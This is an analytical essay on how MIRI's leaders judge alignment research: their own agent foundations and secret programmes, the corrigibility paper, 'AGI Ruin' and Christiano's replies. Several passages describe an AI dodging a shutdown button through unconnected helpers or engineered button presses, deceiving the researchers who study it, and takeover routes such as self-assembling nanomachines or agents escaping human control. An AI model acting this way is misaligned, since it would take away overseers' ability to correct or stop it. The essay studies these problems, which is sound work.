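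Soares is pessimistic about alignment because hardly anyone works on its central difficulty, and he sums up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He says it is "flatly false" that his pessimism comes from alignment being extraordinarily difficult technically. He considers it a normal problem of mastering a scientific field. Intelligence may be more complicated than physics, he argues, but people can look into their own minds in a way that they can't look into atoms. He would still have hope despite one unusual difficulty, which is that researchers probably have to master general intelligence before they have spent much time working with it, since he expects humanity to kill itself by accident within a few years of having generally intelligent systems unless a pivotal act prevents it.

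In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Christiano reports that MIRI thinks prosaic alignment is "probably impossible". If so, MIRI's researchers could be open-minded about alignment in general and still reject nearly every proposal they receive, since most are prosaic. "Probably" leaves a little room, but they would start out almost as doubtful about a prosaic proposal as Yampolskiy would.

### Whether the difference matters in practice

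The distinction between impossible in principle and inadequate so far hardly matters to a laboratory that wants to launch a superintelligence next year, because Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy would all tell it to stop. Yudkowsky can admit that alignment is possible with unlimited retries without having to approve any current proposal, because nobody will ever get unlimited retries.

The beliefs come apart over what to do with more time and more people. If alignment is impossible, neither helps, and the only safe policy is never to build a superintelligence. If it is merely difficult, a temporary halt could be enough. Soares guessed in 2022 that the research he considers most relevant would take a century at its current rate, with three to six people on it. He thought fifty people might include one who finds the thread that unravels the whole knot. That guess makes sense only if there is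 a solution to find. (MIRI's judgment from 2022 onward has been that the available time is too short.)

The beliefs could also be separated by a proof, from assumptions outsiders could check, that a particular general AI would keep its goal through every self-modification with a total risk of failure below 1 per cent. Such a proof would refute anyone who says no method can exist, unless they mean no perfect method. Yampolskiy could keep his position by replying that some risk remains, but Yudkowsky and Soares would have to find a false assumption or approve the design.

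In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that an impossibility proof would have to show that one of two things can't be done with a low total probability of failure: keeping an AI's goals knowably stable while it modifies itself many times, or reliably tying those goals to the results the programmers intended. The halting argument and its successors do not meet this standard, because they rule out error-free procedures that cover every program. A theorem would meet it by showing that every design capable enough to matter has a high minimum probability of failure.

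Without a proof either way, the best evidence would come from a serious attempt. If a few hundred researchers spent thirty years trying many different approaches to the central difficulty and made no progress, Soares's claim that the problem is normally hard would look doubtful. By his own account, nobody has yet made an attempt on that scale.

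## MIRI's verdicts on its own research, 2014 to 2020

Between 2014 and 2020 MIRI itself worked on the central difficulty, with far fewer people than Soares thinks the problem needs. It ran three overlapping programmes: agent foundations from 2014, a machine-learning agenda from 2016, and a mostly secret programme from 2017. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute and Soares was its executive director for most of this period, so both had reason to judge the work kindly.

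### Agent foundations

MIRI's first research agenda was mathematical. Its researchers studied how an idealised agent should assign probabilities to claims it has no time to prove, how it should decide when other agents can predict its choices, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They found such problems by imagining that they had a computer the size of Jupiter and had to design an aligned AI, then working on whatever they still would not know how to do.

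In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explains that solving these problems would not directly tell anyone how to build an aligned AI. The purpose was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example is infinity. At ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI hoped to clear up similar confusion about words like "optimization" and "aiming", which Soares said he still could not explain without great care.

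Agent foundations was a research direction, not a plan. It was "on target" only if confusion about basic concepts was the actual obstacle to alignment.

### A proposal that failed its authors' requirements

The 2015 corrigibility paper came out of this programme. Besides its four general conditions, it sets five requirements for the scoring rule of an agent with a shutdown button:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
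2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The paper tests a proposal called utility indifference, which came from one of its own authors, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The idea is to pay the agent compensation for being shut down, so that it expects the same score either way:

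- If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its running score.
- If somebody does, it gets its shutdown score, plus the expected running score without a press, minus the expected shutdown score with one.

The agent in the earlier example scored 10 for running and 2 for shutting down. The compensation is 8, so the agent now expects 10 in both cases. Deceiving the operators would lower that to 9 either way, so it has no reason to deceive them. It also gains nothing by provoking someone to press the button. Once someone presses it, the compensation is fixed, and the agent does best by shutting down properly.

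The agent can fail the fourth requirement when it builds a helper. Suppose it would lose 0.1 points by connecting the helper to the button. If it leaves the helper unconnected, pressing the button no longer stops everything, and the shutdown score falls from 2 to 0. But the compensation rises by the same amount. The agent expects 10 points without the connection and 9.9 with it, so it leaves the helper unconnected.

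The simplest version can also fail the third requirement. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be good, with a running score of 14, or faulty, with a running score of 6. The agent can arrange for the operators to press the button whenever the machine is faulty. The button then stays unpressed only when the machine is good, so the expected running score without a press is 14, and the compensation raises the score after a press to 14 too. This raises the agent's expected score from 10 to 14 without improving the machine, which gives the agent an incentive to make sure that bad news leads to a shutdown. Researchers can remove this incentive by calculating the compensation differently, but that gives the agent no reason to connect the helper.

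Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, reprints an email in which Yudkowsky says that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work", as he and his colleague Benya Fallenstein had noticed. Yudkowsky still counts it as a lot of conceptual progress, because people had previously only joked that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch. He thought somebody next had to solve the problem for an agent with unlimited computing power, and much later for whatever machine-learning methods developers were using.

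This is good evidence about the critics' standard because the requirements were public, the proposal came from a collaborator, and anyone who can do the arithmetic can see why it fails. Yudkowsky's praise also shows that he can completely reject a proposal as a solution and still value it as research.

### Logical induction

MIRI had more success with uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. If the trillionth digit of pi is 7, this follows from the definition of pi, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must give it a probability of 1. A person who has not done the calculation would rightly say one in ten.

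In 2016, Scott Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues proposed logical induction, a theory of such judgments. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a betting market. Each day the reasoner posts a price between zero and one dollar for every mathematical sentence, and a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. A theorem prover outputs more proven sentences each day. A trader is a program that uses the prices to determine what to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

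A trader's net worth on a given day has one value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that the theorem prover's announcements have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values across all days has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that it risks only a limited sum and can win an unlimited one. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

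Suppose the reasoner keeps paying 30 cents for shares in claims that some distant digit of pi is 7. If a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader who sells it the shares makes an average of 20 cents on each. By keeping its bets small until earlier ones settle, the trader can limit its losses and keep making money forever. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore lower its price towards 10 cents or, if there is a fast way to predict the digits, learn to use it.

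Garrabrant and his colleagues also found an algorithm that meets the criterion. It gives each efficient trader a budget, combines the traders into one, and every day searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out.

The proof settles the subproblem as stated, and a mathematician can check it without trusting anyone's security mindset. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, so it sets no useful limit on how long the beliefs may stay bad. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. The criterion covers only beliefs, so a reasoner could satisfy it perfectly and still have terrible goals.

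Soares wrote in 2018 that, with this result, researchers had gone from having no such theory to having one, and were therefore "a little less confused than we were before". He said that the result had no practical relevance for people working in machine learning, and that it did not fully answer even the question of how to reason about mathematics with probabilities.

### What outside reviewers thought

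Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, reviewed MIRI's work in 2016. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics took part in the review. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

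Most of the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The foundation summed up its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems was crucial, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The foundation gave MIRI $500,000, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. The review's one large gap was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from a presentation.

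Soares accepted much of the criticism. Logical induction had grown out of two of the papers under review, and he agreed that neither was particularly compelling on its own. One reviewer wrote that the second paper added very little to what was already known, and Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of that review. Another reviewer found gaps in the same paper's proofs, and MIRI published clarifications.

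Before the reviews came in, he had also predicted their results, giving none of the four written papers more than a 25 per cent chance of a "good" verdict from the outside academics. He gave 10 per cent to a paper on software that reasons about its own proofs, the only one that impressed its outside reviewer. These forecasts show he knew how the work looked to other people. But MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, bad reviews were hardly evidence against the work, and MIRI had protected it from the test in much the way its opponents complain about.

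The reviewers also had substantive objections. One expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and so be unaffected by paradoxes of logical self-reference. Soares answered that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work very well either. Another adviser thought that guarantees about the distant future were the wrong thing to study, since a system could be certain of something it had not proved as long as more computing would eventually correct any error. Soares replied that he was using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in what is understood about good reasoning. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of how the AI reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people build first.

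Dewey gave his own view in a 2017 essay on the part of the agenda that seeks a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision-making. He put the chance that a mature version of this work would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 per cent if little other alignment research was done, and about 10 per cent allowing for the alternatives. Of those, he preferred training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He had looked for cases in which someone used a complete set of axioms describing an AI system to fix a problem in it, or to design a system without the problem, but found none.

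Soares replied that the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents, since later engineers could use them to identify the tools a problem called for. He worried about early design choices that seem small, such as the 1970s decision to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later.

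Dewey still thought the programme's 10 per cent chance was worth supporting in a field that almost nobody else would fund, and that MIRI was about the right size for it. His forecast about deep learning has since become a bigger problem for MIRI. In an autumn 2023 poll, reported in a strategy update (MIRI 2024), the median estimate of MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away. That is within the 20 years that Open Philanthropy's advisers had in mind, so if deep learning produces AGI first, it will be the case in which they thought agent foundations least likely to help.

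### The machine-learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, for making systems descended from the machine learning of the time safe. Its problems included how to notice when training examples leave a concept ambiguous, penalise large side effects, and get a system to do a task well enough rather than as thoroughly as possible. This agenda was much closer to prosaic alignment, so it could have shown whether MIRI judged that approach less harshly when its own staff were pursuing it.

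The programme hardly lasted long enough for MIRI to judge it. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) still calls the problems highly important, but reports that the work had been "less obviously tractable" than the other agendas. Its researchers had left on good terms for other projects. MIRI does not say whether they left because the work was going badly or the work stopped because they left, so this is weak evidence of a considered verdict.

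MIRI also graded its public research each year against its own predictions. On its scale, 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. The grades for 2018 come from MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), and the predictions are in brackets.

| Area of research | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 2 (3) |
| Reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, including logical uncertainty | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 2 (2) | 1 (3) |
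| Delegating safely to successors and other agents | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 (2) |
| Keeping a system's parts from working against the whole | | | | 2 (2) |
| Other | | | | 2 (2) |

Until 2017 no grade was lower than MIRI had predicted, and in 2018 none was higher. MIRI warned that the 2018 grades did not measure its overall progress, since it had kept more of that year's work private than it expected. Still, its researchers were willing to give themselves a 1 in public. But the scale measures a year's progress, so even a 5 is little evidence of how much of the problem was left.

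### The secret programme

By 2018 Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein had put most of their hope in a different line of research. They wanted a new foundation for optimisation, as broadly useful as gradient descent but designed from the start to be transparent and alignable. Gradient descent trains a neural network by making many small adjustments, each of which reduces its errors. They also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could easily understand as thinking, and to experiment in software with deeper alignment problems than anyone had tried before.

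The new work needed engineers as well as mathematicians, and MIRI grew quickly. It spent just under $2.1 million in 2017 and $3.75 million in 2018. MIRI (2019) reported in a fundraising appeal adding eight research staff in two years, against a goal of about ten. MIRI (2024) gives a range for its annual expenses, with a high of $7.7 million in 2020.

MIRI published almost none of the results. Soares explained that ideas about how to align an optimiser might also help people build more powerful ones, and that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this. He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to get useful outside criticism and for donors to judge whether the work deserved support.

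He was still hopeful about it. He wrote that there were many "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" ways to attempt such a thing, but he believed that MIRI's own approach might succeed. Nobody involved expected the research to fail soon, and some hoped that it might eventually lead to a way to work on every basic problem in aligning an AI for limited tasks. He admitted that the case so far rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Yudkowsky would probably have given an outsider with a similar case little encouragement.

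MIRI's reports became more pessimistic over the next two years. In its review of 2018, MIRI called its progress "steady and significant" but much slower than it wanted. In December 2019 it still described the progress as steady, but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more gently reported "less concrete progress than we expected".

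Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution of the research, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory. The work stopped partly because he thought it was moving too slowly to be ready before AGI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began looking for something new. Soares still had some hope in the theory.

MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size through 2021 and 2022, without trying to expand it, and continued some work on the secret programme on a smaller scale. The two leaders applied the verdict to their earlier research too. In 2022 Soares counted his own years of work on alignment as a failure, and MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that the field has made little progress relative to what the problem requires, "including at MIRI".

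### Whether MIRI went easier on itself

MIRI does not seem to have called any research programme adequate, including its own, even at its most hopeful.

MIRI was more generous in judging which research was "on target". In 2018 Soares dismissed efforts to make current systems more robust, because he thought an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. He thought MIRI's secret programme addressed the real problem. He also named Christiano, who was then at OpenAI and whose approach relied on machine learning, as a top-tier researcher taking "a straight shot at the core problems".

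MIRI's verdicts followed a common rule, which was to approve of work that directly addressed the central difficulty. But MIRI also decided what that difficulty was and chose its own research to match, so it could apply the rule fairly and still favor its own research. Dewey, who thought people could probably get a long way by training AI on human reasoning, would have sorted the same projects differently.

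The secret programme also had an advantage over outside proposals, because Yudkowsky and Soares could judge it by private results and their sense of how it was developing, while they judged most other people's work by published arguments. Outsiders don't have this information, so they can't tell whether the programme was closed at the right time. Yudkowsky and Soares gave it up because it was slow and they had lost hope. They did not announce that it had assumed the central difficulty away, which is their usual complaint about other proposals. The closure shows that they would abandon a project they had spent years and millions of dollars on, but the failure of utility indifference is better evidence that they held their own work to the same standard as other people's, because that test was public.

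Soares and his colleagues said in 2020 that losing faith in their own approach had not made them less pessimistic about the alternatives. This is reasonable, since one failed approach does not make the others work. But they had been too hopeful about their own research despite knowing it better than anyone. People are often too hopeful about their own ideas and too doubtful about other people's, and MIRI's account of the failure does not rule that out here.

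## MIRI's judgment from 2022 onward that no technical path looks viable

Nine months after Soares reported that MIRI's main project had largely failed, Yudkowsky still had no replacement for it. In September 2021 he held an online question session with invited, mostly anonymous participants, which MIRI later published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). When someone asked how he would reassign everyone's research if he were dictator, he said that he didn't know and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

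He hoped for a "miracle", meaning a pleasant surprise that proved some part of his view of the problem wrong, and he wanted researchers to be ready to use one. He was pessimistic mainly because he expected alignment research, at its current pace, to fall far short of what AGI would require, however many years remained before it arrived.

Another participant asked whether the obstacle was technical or political. Yudkowsky called it technical, because no plausible alliance of projects or governments could stop somebody else from building a lethal AI a few months or years later. The participant replied that this sounded like humanity's failure to coordinate. Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a world in which humanity shared a telepathic mind. So he called the problem technical partly because he had already ruled out a political solution, and MIRI later changed its mind about ruling one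 out.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". Despite the date, only the title and the last answer were jokes. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, summarises the post's main claim as being that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy or is on track to find one.

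Yudkowsky proposed that people try to raise the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling counts as the same gain. Raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand is therefore worth about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent. This gives a researcher who expects to fail a reason to keep working, so the post was not advice to give up. The reply accepts the forecast for the sake of argument and objects only to the attitude, which its author finds depressing. The "outs" in its title are the cards that could still rescue a losing hand in a card game.

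Not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. In a 2021 survey, three of its researchers put the risk that misaligned AI would ruin humanity's future at 66, 70 and 70 per cent, while two others put it at 96 and 98 per cent. These five may not represent the whole staff.

Soares's pessimism also predated the post. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that he put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5 per cent. He became more hopeful after meeting other people in the field at a conference in Puerto Rico, then less so when the political situation worsened and he decided that those people understood the problem less well than he had thought.

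### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of lethal difficulties, "AGI Ruin", gives his reasons in 43 numbered points. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI much more intelligent than people could kill them all. It might order DNA by email and persuade somebody to mix the resulting proteins, which would assemble into tiny machines.
2. Waiting doesn't help. Yudkowsky expects about five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so somebody has to use an aligned AI to stop them.
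3. The first attempt with such a powerful AI must succeed, because a failure leaves nobody to learn from it.
4. Developers can train the AI only where its mistakes are survivable. Its good behaviour must then carry over to situations very unlike its training.
5. Current methods give no assurance of this. Rewarding an AI for reaching a goal does not make it want that goal, the people who rate its behaviour make systematic errors, and nobody can read its thoughts well enough to check.
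6. An AI that wants exactly what humanity wants is too complicated for a first attempt. A corrigible one must accept correction although almost any goal gives it a reason to resist, which Yudkowsky compares to teaching a system that is good at arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555.
7. The field is not making real progress on any of this and could not recognise such progress if it happened.

The objections to training would matter much less without the deadline and the single attempt. An opponent could therefore answer the argument without a working method of alignment, by showing that a weak, safe AI would be enough to stop the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky replies that people have looked for such a use for a weak AI and found none, and that there is no reason to expect one to exist. But many alignment researchers expected AI to improve gradually and saw no need for a single decisive act, so they had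 little reason to join the search. Their absence makes its failure weaker evidence that no such use exists.

Yudkowsky rejects every existing proposal, writing that no candidate plan survives once he points out its "giant visible gaping holes". He also says that some of his own analysis is certainly mistaken, though he doesn't promise that correcting the mistakes would give more reason for hope.

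### How the wording changed

By January 2024, MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities because of the lack of progress in alignment research. In a strategy update published that month by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope in a timely technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also gained hope in politics, because the public and policymakers had reacted to warnings about extinction more sensibly than it had predicted. It still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed even worse.

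In the April newsletter, Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined MIRI's communications team, described MIRI as "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time. By December, MIRI was saying that alignment research, its own included, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". In its January update, it had only predicted that research would be too slow. MIRI also said in December that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

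In 2025 MIRI shifted its emphasis from the researchers' speed to their methods. It stated in a briefing that year that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods is human extinction. The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is worded almost identically but omits "expected", so it reads as a certainty.

Yudkowsky and Soares make three separate arguments for the claim in the book. First, nobody has a plan that works even on paper. Second, even careful people with such a plan would probably fail to make it work on the first attempt that mattered, much as a new rocket engine tends to explode in its first full-scale test after every component has passed its own. Third, the companies will not be careful, because they are racing each other.

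A critic who thinks the claim is not literally true has proposed building a collective of human-level AIs and never a single superintelligence. He answers only the first two arguments, since he accepts that companies might not follow his plan. He thinks the plan's chance of failing for the reasons in those two arguments is below 90 per cent. One reader replied that the book's phrase "current techniques" might include the companies' current plans, so a plan that no company intends to follow would not be a counterexample. That reading makes the book's claim easier to defend, but it also makes the claim partly about companies and less about alignment.

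MIRI's statements in 2026 have been mostly about politics. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), its June newsletter, MIRI says that its work since 2024 has been to inform policymakers and the public about the dangers of frontier AI and the need for a global halt. Later that year, MIRI published a memo warning that AI agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control. Aaron Scher also wrote, in a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf, that the policy world has only recently become aware of the danger.

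### Four different claims

MIRI's leaders make at least four claims in these texts, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | Where they make it most clearly | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No existing proposal works. | "Death with Dignity", "AGI Ruin", the 2025 book | One proposal that survives a hostile review |
| No research direction will mature in time. | The 2021 discussion, MIRI's January 2024 update, MIRI's December 2024 update | Much faster alignment research, or much slower progress towards AGI |
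| The field is working on the wrong problems. | The 2021 discussion, "AGI Ruin", MIRI's January 2024 update | Many researchers working directly on the central difficulty |
| Developers would not carry out a good plan properly. | The 2021 discussion, the 2025 book | Companies that accept long delays for the sake of safety |

Only the claim that no existing proposal works is a judgment that the proposals themselves are inadequate. A research direction could be sound but take forty years, which is more time than anyone has. If Yudkowsky rejects a plan because companies would botch it, he has not found a flaw in the plan, and a more careful developer could still use it.

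The claim about the field is the most sweeping. In 2021 Yudkowsky described most alignment work as "fake or pointless or predictable", and blamed researchers for choosing projects they knew would succeed and lead to a publishable paper. But he said something might go right if the field had ten more people like Christiano, even though he thought Christiano's basic ideas were all wrong. He also praised Armstrong's work on the shutdown problem and a proposal by Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, for an AI that does not pursue its goal as hard as it can. In the terms of Soares's comparison, Yudkowsky judged some work "on target" but flatly denied that any of it was "adequate".

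Yudkowsky also made exceptions to his complaint about developers. He believed that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather cooperate than destroy the world, but he worried about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them. He expected many developers to build an unaligned AI happily, because it would be exciting or profitable and they would not expect it to destroy the world. He feared that others would steal the code, or rush to build one because they thought a rival was about to.

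### The technical work that continued

MIRI has kept doing alignment research. In January 2024 it said it would continue its existing programmes and expand its research team, though at a lower priority than policy and communication. In December it still supported "some" alignment research. This research, including Max Harms's work on corrigibility, has continued into 2026 as a much smaller part of what MIRI does. MIRI also set up a technical governance team in 2024, but that team works on regulation and its enforcement, so its work should not count as alignment research.

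Someone can continue the research while thinking it will come too late, because MIRI does not want to halt AI forever and somebody will eventually need a way to align it. Gretta Duleba managed MIRI's communications team and helped Yudkowsky with the 2025 book. She left MIRI early in 2026 and now works on technical alignment with Wentworth.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the January update. She agreed that MIRI could help with regulation in the short term, but thought research was what it did best in the longer term. She wanted more experimental work and theory that could support safety standards, and expected more from persuading the companies' decision-makers than from regulation within three years. She did not say alignment research would succeed in time, so her objection is weak evidence against the main judgment.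 Yudkowsky and Soares went further than the update in the other direction, and thought people should not attempt technical alignment until human intelligence enhancement had made some of them smarter.

MIRI also approved of at least one outside group, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs alignment experiments. MIRI called itself a fan of Redwood, helped set up a shared office for it and other organisations, and often sent researchers and engineers there. In 2021 Yudkowsky had not ruled out working with Redwood himself. He had a few machine-learning ideas, which he called "stupid", and wanted to try them in a closed project with a handful of trusted people. He did not think that every experiment was a waste of time, though none of this shows that he expected anything to work.

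### Christiano's reply

Two weeks after "AGI Ruin" appeared, Christiano published the main expert reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". By then he had left OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and that dangerous systems could exist soon. His general complaint is that Yudkowsky raises good considerations but draws conclusions far more confident than his arguments support.

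Christiano's strongest objection is that people can learn a good deal about alignment from weaker systems, though he accepts that they must get it right on the first critical attempt. They can build small models of alignment failures, try to meet interpretability standards that are still out of reach, and work on open theoretical questions. Unlike in ordinary engineering, nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it builds something more powerful. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

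If Christiano is right, there is much less support for the claim that research cannot succeed in time. The claim that developers will not act properly then matters more, since a company could still ignore excellent evidence from weaker systems.

Christiano also expects AI systems to contribute to research well before any of them could overpower humanity. They could speed up alignment research, help demonstrate the danger, and take up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow. Many modest contributions could therefore do the job that Yudkowsky assigns to a pivotal act. Christiano thinks checking research is generally easier than producing it, so people could use an AI's work without trusting the AI.

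Yudkowsky had answered versions of both objections before Christiano published them. In "AGI Ruin" he asks when an AI would first try to look more aligned than it is. If we know nothing else, we might guess that this happens after about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence have appeared. The rest would then appear only after AIs had begun to deceive the people who study them. That is a good reason not to trust clean results from later systems. But Yudkowsky himself says this guess rests on ignorance, and it would still let researchers study about half of the problems before any deception began.

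A participant in the 2021 discussion suggested something close to Christiano's idea of getting help from AI. People would use AI only on narrow tasks where they could understand why each action was good, and would gradually automate more of their research that way. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could fool people with its explanations, or manipulate them in ways they would not understand even afterwards, so they would need to know it was aligned before reading its explanations. The participant answered that he did not mean to start with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky then objected that the careful method would take the equivalent of fifty years longer than the careless one, and that somebody would steal the code and end the world first.

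By the end of this exchange he was objecting more to the method's speed than to its safety, so the strength of his answer depends on how much time developers will have. Soares's argument about a sharp left turn, which he had described a few days before Christiano's reply, is a different answer, that lessons from weaker systems may not apply after such a turn. Neither man has shown that the early systems will be too weak to help or too dangerous to use.

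### The forecasts behind the judgment

Whether research will succeed in time depends on when AGI arrives and how much research alignment needs. The clearest evidence of MIRI's forecast for AGI's arrival is the autumn 2023 poll of its researchers. The median answer was nine years, which points to 2032, and the mean was 14.6. Most answers were below ten years, though one researcher said 52. MIRI's 2025 briefing also warns of a catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives "this decade". Neither date has passed, so events up to late 2026 cannot settle either forecast.

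Some later events fit the shorter estimates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his warning that companies are racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the company has no clear solution for aligning such systems. That would support MIRI's view that nobody has an adequate proposal, but the OECD's summary is machine-generated, and the reported admission that there is no clear solution yet is weaker than a claim that no direction is promising.

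Yudkowsky's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2021 he said that GPT-3 did not scale and that he expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing and planning. Language models have since become far more capable, and GPT-4 was among the systems that made MIRI more worried. He had also admitted that AI might spend some time at interesting levels below superintelligence before it improved itself rapidly, though he wasn't sure this would help. Christiano's reply requires such a period. In late 2026 MIRI itself referred to a series of incidents with rogue AIs, so people are getting at least some warning from systems that cannot yet kill everyone.

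His political forecast was too gloomy even by MIRI's account. In 2021 he thought the world would never coordinate to stop AI, and campaigning to make the public afraid might gain only a few months. By late 2026 MIRI could point to AI company heads and more than a thousand employees calling for a possible slowdown. No halt has followed, but MIRI's leaders have previously underestimated how people would react, and they changed their strategy when they noticed.

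The forecast of how much research alignment needs matters more than the forecast of when AGI will arrive, and has less evidence behind it. Soares guessed that the most relevant work would take a century at the 2022 rate. If AGI is nine years away, research would have to go about eleven times as fast. Even the MIRI researcher who expected AGI in 52 years left only about half the time needed. On those numbers, a large mistake about the date of AGI would not change the verdict.

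A commenter on the January 2024 update thought that people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. He estimated that only ten to twenty people had developed original lines of attack, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. He compared the field to late nineteenth-century physics, in which researchers spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. He argued that research in a small field can likewise look hopeless until somebody drops a wrong assumption. If he is right about the ten years, the median answer in MIRI's poll implies a close race between solving alignment and building dangerous AI.

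Another commenter worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research seemed to make progress. MIRI's staff replied that if they were wrong about how hard real progress is, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects too.

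## Yudkowsky's review of iterated amplification

On 16 March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote down his objections to iterated amplification, the alignment method Paul Christiano was then developing. MIRI published them in May with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. This is the most detailed review on record by any of the adversarial critics. "AGI Ruin", written four years later, shows little about how Yudkowsky would examine any one plan, because it dismissed every existing alignment plan at once.

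Yudkowsky called the text "basically unedited" and warned that he might be criticising his own misunderstanding. Christiano answered that the difficulties were all legitimate and that Yudkowsky had described them fairly well but misunderstood some of Christiano's current beliefs. So their disagreement is mostly about how hard the problems are, not whether they exist.

### How the method works

The method starts with a person and an AI assistant too weak to do much harm. Two steps then repeat:

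1. **Amplification.** The person takes a question that is too hard for either of them, splits it into smaller questions, gives these to many copies of the assistant, and combines the answers. The team is slow, but it can do more than any of its members.
2. **Distillation.** Developers train a new AI to imitate the team, so that it does quickly what the team did slowly. This AI is the assistant in the next round.

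Suppose the person always has ten assistants and distillation loses nothing. The first new assistant can do the work of ten, the second the work of a hundred, and the sixth the work of a million, though the person never handles more than ten answers at a time.

Christiano hopes that the person's good intentions survive every round. The AI learns by copying a well-meaning team more capable than itself, rather than by earning rewards for good results. The assistants do not have to know what humanity values, as long as they try to help the user and leave the user in control.

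Christiano modeled iterated amplification on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a search finds better ones by playing out what might follow from each. Developers train the network to predict what the search will find, then start a new search with the improved network.

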